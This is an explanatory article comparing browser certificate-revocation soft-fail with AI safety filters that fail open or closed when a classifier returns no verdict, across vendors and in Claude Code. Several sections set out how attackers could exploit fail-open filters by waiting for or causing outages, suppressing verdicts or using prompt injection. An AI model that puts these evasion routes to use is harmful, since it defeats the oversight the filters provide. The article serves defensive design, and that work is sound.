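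The limits on how long a CA can reuse a domain check matter more once the owner has regained control. Suppose a hijacker holds a domain for one day and passes a CA's check. Under the limits in force until March 2026, the hijacker could return 398 days later, get another certificate without a new check, and use it for 398 more days. That is 796 days in total if nobody noticed. From March 2029 the total will be 57 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reuse a check for no more than seven hours by 2028, so with a 160-hour certificate, the hijacker would have about a week.

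A domain owner who discovers a hijacking quickly may be worse off if the fraudulent certificate lasts six days rather than 47. The CA must revoke a 47-day certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that its domain check was unreliable, but it has no such duty for a six-day one. A hijacker who expects to be discovered could therefore request a six-day certificate and use it until it expires.

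## What do AI safety filters do when the classifier does not answer?

When an AI safety filter returns no verdict, some products let the request through and others block it. The filter is a classifier or moderation service, separate from the main model, that checks a prompt, an answer or an action. Vendors usually sell it as a "guardrail" or "content filter". An application built on an AI model often has to wait for the filter's result before it can continue, as a browser does when it checks whether a certificate has been revoked.

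### How a request passes through a filter

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a cloud provider. A customer's question typically goes through these steps:

1. The software sends the question to a classifier and waits for a verdict.
2. If the verdict is "allow", the question goes to the model.
3. The software sends the model's answer to a classifier and waits again.
4. If the verdict is "allow", the customer sees the answer.

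A chatbot that can take actions, such as cancelling a booking, needs more checks. Microsoft lets customers place classifiers at four points: the user's input, the action the model proposes, the data the action returns, and the final output.

The cloud provider may run the filter as part of its own service, or the travel company can install a gateway, a program that all its requests to AI models pass through, and connect a filter to that. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes how this works in its widely used open-source gateway. The gateway sends the filter the text, images and proposed actions from a request. The filter replies with a verdict to block the request, let it through, or let it through with changes, such as removing a customer's social security number.

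The verdict can fail to arrive for several reasons:

- **Timeout:** the classifier takes longer than the software is willing to wait.
- **Outage:** the software can't reach the classifier, or the classifier has an internal error.
- **Rate limit:** the customer has used up its quota of checks.
- **Misconfiguration:** the settings name a classifier that doesn't exist, or the software lacks permission to use it.

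LiteLLM can retry a check that timed out or lost its connection, but each attempt gets the full time limit. With a limit of five seconds and one retry, a customer could wait ten seconds before LiteLLM handles the request without a verdict.

### Microsoft's filter

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, has a built-in filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an error. If it blocks an answer, the application receives a reply with the success status code (200), but with the finish_reason field set to "content_filter".

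As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* also states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". Microsoft's *Content filtering* already contained this rule in October 2024, and by November 2025 Microsoft had documented the same behaviour for its wider range of hosted models.

The reply includes an error object with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Everything else in Microsoft's example looks like an ordinary success. The status is 200 and the finish_reason is "length", which can also be true of an answer that passed the filter. An application that checks only those two values will show the customer an unfiltered answer.

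Microsoft therefore advises developers to check for the error object. The service is fail-open, and Microsoft mentions no setting that would make it block the answer instead. Customers who want their application to fail closed have to write code that discards any answer that comes with this error.

Microsoft describes this case under a heading about the filter not running on the completion (the model's answer). It's less clear what happens if the filter fails while checking the prompt, although "your request still completes" suggests the prompt would go to the model unchecked. Microsoft also monitors the service separately for abuse, so it may still notice a harmful request that the filter missed, but probably after the user has received the answer.

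### Google's filter

Google's Model Armor filter can screen prompts and responses for the Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three conditions under which the platform skips screening and continues with the request: Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, it has an internal error, or Google doesn't offer it in the platform's region. Google warns that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

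Configuration problems cause errors instead. A request fails if it names a set of filter rules that doesn't exist in the region. Problems with permissions or quotas also produce errors when the customer has set Model Armor to block violations.

Treating the two cases differently makes some sense. An outage is usually short, and the customer can't do anything about it. A configuration error lasts until the customer fixes it, and an error message is a good way to get their attention. But this reasoning doesn't fit the missing region, because the filter would be absent from every request there.

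The Gemini platform also has its own simpler safety filters, but whether they serve as a backup seems to depend on how the customer set up Model Armor. Both sets of filters can run if the customer applies Model Armor to a whole project, but if the customer attaches Model Armor rules to a single request, the platform ignores its own filters for that request. If the Model Armor check is then skipped, probably only the model's own training is left to prevent a harmful answer.

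When the platform skips the check, nothing in an ordinary reply shows it. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, says that a successful reply with no sign of blocking "does not prove that screening ran". It advises customers to turn on Google's logging service and count skipped checks separately from checks that found nothing.

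### Filters that leave the decision to the application

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells its filters under the name Bedrock Guardrails. In June 2026 it added a way to run individual checks without calling a model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the application receives the results and decides what to do, because the checks don't block or pass anything themselves.

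AWS returns different error codes when the service is down, has an internal fault or has received too many requests. The developer's code for handling those errors determines whether the check fails open or closed. If that code ignores all errors, perhaps to keep the application from crashing, the filter fails open, though the developer may not have intended it to.

MuleSoft, which makes gateways for business software, waits five seconds by default for Bedrock Guardrails to answer and rejects the request if it does not. Customers can set the time limit anywhere from one to 30 seconds, and can turn on a fail-open option that lets traffic through unmoderated.

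AWS also lets a company require the same guardrail for all its accounts. This setup fails closed when it is misconfigured. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, a wrong guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock request across the affected organisation fail. That is disruptive, but somebody will notice it within minutes.

### A misspelled name in OpenAI's library

OpenAI publishes Guardrails, a library that developers can add to their applications. If a check can't run, the library by default reports that the check found nothing wrong, and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". Developers can switch to "Fail-Secure Mode", in which the library raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it.

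OpenAI's example of a check that can't run is an invalid model name, which is a configuration error rather than an outage. This makes the default riskier than it may sound, because a configuration error can go unnoticed for longer. In an application that handles 100 requests a minute, a ten-minute filter outage lets 1,000 requests through unchecked, while a misspelled classifier name that nobody notices for two weeks lets through about 2 million.

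A developer could catch the mistake by sending a test prompt that the filter should block. But a test with only harmless prompts would pass, because the library returns the same result for a harmless prompt as for a check that never ran.

### Different defaults within one gateway

LiteLLM's general-purpose connection for filters is fail-closed by default, on the grounds that "a guardrail is usually a security control". The gateway blocks the request if it can't reach the filter, if the filter returns an error, or if the reply is unreadable. The same default applies when the filter checks answers, so a filter failure can prevent the user from receiving an answer that the model has already finished.

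Operators can relax the rule with either of two settings. One lets requests through only when the gateway can't reach the filter. The other lets them through after any error. LiteLLM calls this second setting "a complete bypass on failure" and recommends it only to operators who need availability more than security. Even with this setting, a valid "block" verdict blocks the request. LiteLLM logs every bypass as a critical event, so operators can set an alarm and count the bypasses.

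Filters from different companies have different defaults. The filter in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* waits 30 seconds and then lets the request through. The filter in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, waits ten seconds and then blocks the request. An operator can set it to allow requests during an outage, but configuration errors always block them. A company that switches filters could therefore change from fail-closed to fail-open without anyone deciding to.

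A single filter can also have different defaults for different failures. Fiddler, which sells AI monitoring software, links its filter to LiteLLM through the general-purpose connection. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server, it blocks the request. But if the server is working and the classifier behind it times out, Fiddler lets the request through unless the operator has changed a separate setting. LiteLLM would then presumably receive what looks like a normal "allow" verdict, so its log of bypasses wouldn't include the failure.

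Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the setting for errors in general but silently ignore it. LiteLLM describes blocking as its existing behaviour, so the filter will probably be stricter than the operator asked for, which is safer than being too lenient.

| System | Default when no verdict arrives | Can the customer change it? | How does the customer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
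| Azure OpenAI filter | Answer goes through | Only in the application's own code | Error object in a reply marked as successful |
| Model Armor on Google's Gemini platform | Request goes through after an outage or internal error | Google mentions no setting | Logging service, if turned on |
| Bedrock standalone checks | Application decides | Yes, in the application's own code | Error code |
| MuleSoft gateway with Bedrock | Request blocked | Yes | Error code |
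| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Request goes through | Yes | Exception, in strict mode |
| LiteLLM, general-purpose connection | Request blocked | Yes | Error, or a log entry if set to fail-open |

The two filters built into a model provider's service, from Microsoft and Google, both let requests through during a filter outage. Gateways vary more but tend to block them. One likely reason is that a provider's default applies to all its customers, including many with harmless applications who would be angry if an outage in a filter they hardly think about blocked their requests. A company that connects a filter to a separate gateway has shown that it cares about the filter.

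### Text that reaches the user before the verdict

Even a filter that is working normally can return its result too late, because chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. By default, Microsoft's filter holds back each portion of the answer until it has checked it. The user sees only checked text, but it arrives in bursts and with a delay.

Microsoft also offers an "Asynchronous Filter", which sends the text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text.

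In a sample log from Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words start to appear one by one. The filter's first results cover 991 characters and find no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. The next result, for the same text, identifies protected material, and the stream stops. By then, most of that text could already have been on the user's screen.

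In 2024 the asynchronous mode was a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. Microsoft's later guide, *Content streaming*, lists the mode as available to all customers. The guide recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Applications that use the asynchronous mode should be able to remove text from the screen after the user has seen it.

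Bedrock Guardrails has a similar option. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) explains that the default mode scans each portion of text before the user receives it, while the asynchronous mode sends each portion immediately and blocks only those that come after a violation. AWS doesn't support masking of sensitive information in asynchronous mode, where the user may read the information before it has been scanned.

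Asynchronous filtering differs from failing open because the filter normally returns a verdict and cuts off an answer it flags. But if the filter stops working partway through, the user has already received the unchecked text. Microsoft's stream includes a count of the characters the filter has fully checked. An application could use it to detect that the filter has fallen behind or stopped, because new text would keep arriving while the count stayed the same.

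### How often filters lapse

Neither Microsoft nor Google gives a figure in these documents for how often a request goes through because the filter didn't run. The closest is Google's word "occasionally".

Detailed public accounts of lapses are also hard to find. As with soft-fail browsers, users have little reason to complain when a fail-open filter breaks, because the chatbot keeps answering. The failure is recorded in an error field or log that only the customer or the provider can read, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that lapses are rare.

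## Which lessons from revocation apply to AI safety filters?

Several papers have applied ideas from certificate revocation to AI, mostly to the credentials of AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions. *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) argues that CRLs and OCSP are too slow for agents whose credentials may need revoking within milliseconds, and suggests stapled responses that stay valid for less than a minute. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) comes closest to applying the lesson of soft-fail. It describes a program that stands between agents and the systems they control. At its stricter settings, the program rejects requests when it can't reach the revocation service, so an attacker can't block that connection and then use an old, compromised certificate.

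*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term "fail-open" to the model itself. In standard models, refusal depends on a single pattern of internal activity, so an attacker who suppresses that pattern gets the model to comply. The paper's method trains models to refuse through several independent patterns instead.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between soft-fail browsers and AI safety filters that fail to return a verdict, so the parallels below are inferences from how the two kinds of system work.

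### Who can cause a missing verdict?

The attacker in the café could defeat soft-fail because the access needed to impersonate the bank was also enough to block the check. On a hosted AI service, the attacker is often the user, who wants a harmful answer. The provider's own servers pass the user's request to the classifier, and the user normally can't interfere with that step, so Langley's "completely useless" doesn't automatically apply. If the classifier fails at random once in a thousand requests, it still checks about 99.9% of harmful ones.

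Users write the text that a safety classifier has to process, so what they write can keep it from returning a verdict. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a second model reviews most of the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists two ways the conversation can prevent a verdict. It may be too long for the classifier, or something in it may trigger a separate safety check that blocks the classifier's request. Retrying doesn't help in the second case, because the same text triggers the check again.

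Claude Code doesn't approve the action automatically in either case. In a fail-open product, a user who found such a text could switch off the filter at will, just as an attacker who controls the network can block a soft-fail revocation check.

A user could also try to overload the classifier. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, warns that companies often give the classifier only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it fails first when traffic rises. Overloading a large service's classifier would take a lot of traffic, but an attacker could instead wait for a busy hour.

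| | Revocation check in a browser | Filter on a hosted AI service | Filter for an agent on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | Someone on the victim's network | The user, or the author of text the model reads | The same people, with the agent's access to the computer |
| Can they block the check? | Yes | Not normally | Often |
| Can one verdict cover later uses? | Yes, for days | Only for identical requests | Only for identical actions |
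| How often is a verdict wrong? | Rarely | More often | More often |
| Who has to adopt a stricter rule? | CAs, browser makers, server developers and site owners | Often one provider | The provider and the computer's owner |

A soft-fail filter is closer to useless when the person or program it restrains also runs the software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. This shows how much a check on someone's own computer depends on their cooperation, although using the mode isn't an attack, since Anthropic offers it.

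The agent itself might also stop requests from reaching the classifier if instructions on a malicious web page lead it to change the computer's network settings. Claude Code's classifier blocks some actions of this kind by default, such as pointing a proxy address at an unrelated outside host.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the rules and keys to a separate machine, where a compromised agent can't forge an approval. A CA's signature likewise protects an OCSP response from forgery, but it didn't stop attackers from blocking the response. The separate machine in *aiAuthZ* also holds secrets on the agent's behalf, so an agent that cuts itself off from the check can't use any tool that needs one of those secrets.

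### Waiting for a failure

An attacker who can't cause a failure can keep trying until one happens. If each request has a probability p of going unfiltered, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unfiltered request in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 693 tries for an even chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the provider makes the filter ten times more reliable, 1,000 tries give only a 9.5% chance, but 10,000 tries give 63% again. A thousand people who each try once have the same combined chance as one person who tries a thousand times.

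Real failures tend to come in clusters. A filter that is down 0.1% of the time might have one 43-minute outage in a 30-day month. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests in a single hour will probably miss it, but one who spreads them evenly over the month sends one about every 43 minutes and is almost certain to hit it. Once a forbidden request succeeds, the attacker can send many more before the outage ends.

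The provider can respond to repeated attempts, which a CA couldn't do when an attacker blocked its responder. If the provider suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, each account has about a 2% chance of getting a harmful request through, and an attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. This works only if the provider counts blocked requests and can recognise when one person has many accounts.

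Attackers may also find it easier to exploit a filter's mistakes than to wait for a one-in-a-thousand outage. A CA's answer about a certificate is nearly always correct, but classifiers make mistakes even when they work normally. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

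Random outages of a fail-open AI safety filter matter most for requests that the filter would reliably block when working. Langley made a similar point about certificates in 2014 on his blog, ImperialViolet. On most sites, an attacker who could intercept traffic could keep the victim on an unencrypted connection, and so had little need for a revoked certificate.

### A verdict for every action

The AI counterpart of Must-Staple is a tool that refuses any action without a fresh, signed verdict. Claude Code already does something close to this. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the agent's proposed actions as part of the request to the model and returns the verdicts with the response. If the response ends before the verdicts arrive, or Claude Code can't read them, it denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", so an attacker can't get an action through by blocking its verdict.

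A proxy between the developer and Anthropic could remove the verdicts and let the rest of the response through. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then treats the session as one the server doesn't review, and sends its own request to a classifier. Browsers did something similar when a website sent no stapled answer, but their second check was soft-fail, whereas Claude Code blocks the action if the second classifier gives no verdict.

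The verdict also has to match the action. If another program changes the action after the review, Claude Code can deny it, because the review no longer covers what would run. This makes a replay attack much harder, since approval to delete one file doesn't help an attacker who wants to delete another. With certificate revocation, a thief could staple an old "good" response to a stolen certificate for days.

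The drawback is that the tool can't collect verdicts in advance, as a web server could with OCSP answers, because the model hasn't yet proposed the actions to be reviewed. When the classifier goes down, work that needs review stops immediately, so the arrangement then behaves more like hard-fail OCSP than like Must-Staple.

Claude Code ends the agent's turn if ten classifier responses in a row contain no verdict. A company's own proxy can cause this by cutting responses short, even if the classifier is working, just as faulty web servers caused error pages for Firefox users.

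*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of these outages by leaving the model out of the decision. Each agent has a "passport" that sets out its identity, capabilities and limits, and fixed rules determine which actions it may take. The system denies an action if the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable. Fixed rules can run without a remote classifier and always give the same result for the same input. They work well for a limit on refunds, but they can't determine whether a paragraph of text would help someone commit a crime.

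Claude Code is less strict about text passed between agents. If the classifier is unavailable when one agent reports a finished task to another, the report still goes through, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Failing open with a warning seems reasonable here because the classifier still has to review most risky actions that follow.

### A smaller classifier as a backup

For an AI safety filter, the closest equivalent to a pushed revocation list is a smaller classifier that runs locally and takes over when the main one doesn't respond. tianpan.co recommends this kind of backup, along with simple pattern matching and stored verdicts for repeated prompts.

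A list can cover certificates because their number is limited and a browser maker can know them all. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, so no company can list the harmful ones in advance. A company can still list things with fixed names, such as forbidden tools or the credentials of suspended agents.

Suppose the main classifier returns no verdict on 0.1% of requests, and a backup catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. A harmful request then has a 0.02% chance of getting through because of an outage. Over 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one gets through this way is 18%, compared with 63% without the backup.

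This assumes the backup makes its mistakes at random. If the backup is a published model, or runs on the attacker's own device, the attacker can test different wordings until one gets past it. They can then keep sending that wording until the main classifier fails, and the chance of success goes back to 63%. A provider can make this harder by keeping the backup on its own servers, but the backup should not share the main classifier's power supply, network or software faults.

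Local safeguards also need updates. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses its permissions but some of the gateways that enforce them don't get the update. Two servers received the revocation, and each was supposed to pass it on to four gateways. In the fault test, the researchers blocked one server's connection to its gateways. That server still confirmed that it had received and stored the revocation. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to its four gateways, which let them all through.

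The researchers deliberately cut off half the gateways, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a provider sending out a new rule needs confirmation from the gateways that they are enforcing it, not just confirmation that the rule has arrived somewhere along the way.

### Permissions that expire

As with short-lived certificates, a provider could let an agent use a risky function, such as issuing refunds, for ten minutes at a time and renew the permission only while the filter is working.

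If the agent normally renews after four minutes, it can keep working through any filter outage of up to six minutes. In a longer outage, it could act without checks for at most ten minutes, or up to 300 actions at 30 a minute. The system therefore fails open during short outages and fails closed during long ones.

This would also limit the damage from a misspelled classifier name that nobody notices for two weeks, as long as each renewal includes a test. The provider could send the filter a prompt it should block and renew the permission only if the filter returned the correct verdict.

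Expiry is less useful when a single request can do the damage, because a model can write a harmful answer in seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that short-lived credentials don't suit long-running agents, and that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a widely trusted organisation that issues credentials automatically and for free. The lack of an equivalent matters less within one provider's service, since the provider can issue the permissions itself.

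Agents may need their certificates renewed more than websites do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated as it continues to operate. An agent can read a malicious web page mid-task that could change its behaviour, whereas a domain rarely changes owners during a visit.

The provider also has to decide what the agent can do after its permission expires. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with a missing or expired certificate keeps only a minimal set of tools for clarifying what the user wants.

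Unlike a blocked web page, a robot that blocks every command could hurt someone, for example if it can't let go of them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary commands if the robot's mission has expired or a check fails, but suggests authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous grip and asking a person for help.

### What stricter filters cost the provider

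An AI provider often runs both the model and the filter, so it can change them together and avoid the coordination problem that defeated Must-Staple. Anthropic could add verdicts to its server's responses and update Claude Code to require them. In August 2026, it stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, which removed one reason to avoid using the classifier. Some coordination problems remain for customers who connect through their own proxies or another company's cloud.

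A provider that wrongly blocks requests may still lose customers to a competitor, because the customers' products stop working. Firefox had the same problem when it blocked pages that Chrome opened. When a harmful request gets through, the person harmed may not be a customer, such as the victim of a scam written with the model, whereas a browser maker's soft-fail policy put its own users at risk. Competition may therefore give AI providers even less reason to fail closed than browser makers had, although laws and bad publicity can give them more.

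Too many interruptions also lead users to turn off safeguards. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, but such a high rate suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them.

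Asking a person is a weak backup when the classifier doesn't return a result. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. People might also pay more attention to a prompt that appears only during an outage, since the testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

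### Making skipped checks visible

Users and site owners rarely learned when a soft-fail browser had skipped a revocation check. An AI filter can also fail unnoticed, for example when an application ignores the error field in Microsoft's reply.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that makes skipped checks visible. Before an agent acts, its software requests a decision from a server. If no decision comes and the agent's role is fail-open, the software saves a marker to disk before letting the action run. In 17,810 calls during three kinds of deliberate failure, Shaw found that every fail-open action left a decision, a marker or both. When the server was slow, 65 actions left both, because the software had stopped waiting before the server finished. Counting markers can therefore overstate the number of missing decisions.

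The server also saves each decision before returning it, which takes time. On Shaw's laptop, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. Many applications wouldn't reach that limit, and faster hardware might raise it.

Records of missing verdicts don't reveal a check that runs but does nothing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes 67 checks that could never fail. They were discovered when a deliberate sabotage didn't trigger them. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where open-source agents call a model. They found checks both before and after the call in 82% of cases, but only 5.3% met all the requirements for the task.

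Langley's broken proxy from 2011 suggests a test for AI filters. An operator can disconnect the classifier in a test version of the application, send a prompt that the filter should block, and see whether it gets through. The operator should also check that the failure triggers an alarm.

The alarm should go to the operator, but not necessarily to the user. In the café example, the user was the victim, and the attacker would have learned nothing new from a warning. On an AI service, an attacker could learn from a notice that the filter is down exactly when to send a forbidden request. Claude Code can safely show that a check failed, because the action then doesn't run.

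### When failing open is reasonable

If a filter fails closed, the whole product goes down whenever the filter does. tianpan.co describes a typical incident in which the main model works normally all night, but every request fails for 40 minutes because the classifier times out. If the model and the filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a fail-closed product is available about 99.8% of the time. Its expected downtime doubles from 43 to 86 minutes a month.

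Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, its safety filter returns no verdict on 0.1% of them, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Over ten days, a fail-closed filter would block 9,999 harmless requests to stop one harmful one. Failing closed is worthwhile only if the harmful request does at least 9,999 times as much damage as a wrongful block. For a travel chatbot, where the model might refuse the request anyway and the same information may be easy to find elsewhere, failing open could well be the better choice.

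The calculation changes if attackers cause outages or wait for them, because more of the unchecked requests are then harmful. If one in 100 is harmful, failing closed is worthwhile once a harmful request does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Operators should therefore base the decision on the share of requests that are harmful during outages, not the average share for the whole month.

People also disagree about how serious the harm is. tianpan.co suggests that a coding assistant may be able to fail open for ten minutes if its output filter mostly catches passwords and other secrets included by accident. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which filters the prompts developers send to coding agents, blocks a prompt if the classifier doesn't return a result within ten seconds. The paper argues that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. Both can be right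 if the coding assistant shows its output only to the developer who already has the secret, and *PolicyGuard* stops secrets from leaving the company.

Failing closed can also let an attacker take the product offline by overloading the classifier. tianpan.co describes a different attack, using strings of about 30 characters that researchers found made the filter Llama Guard 3 wrongly block more than 97% of requests containing them. An attacker could hide such a string in a template that many users share. Failing open wouldn't prevent this attack, because the filter still returns a "block" verdict.

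An operator can let some functions fail open and make others fail closed. During a filter outage, a shop's chatbot could keep answering questions about delivery times but stop issuing refunds.
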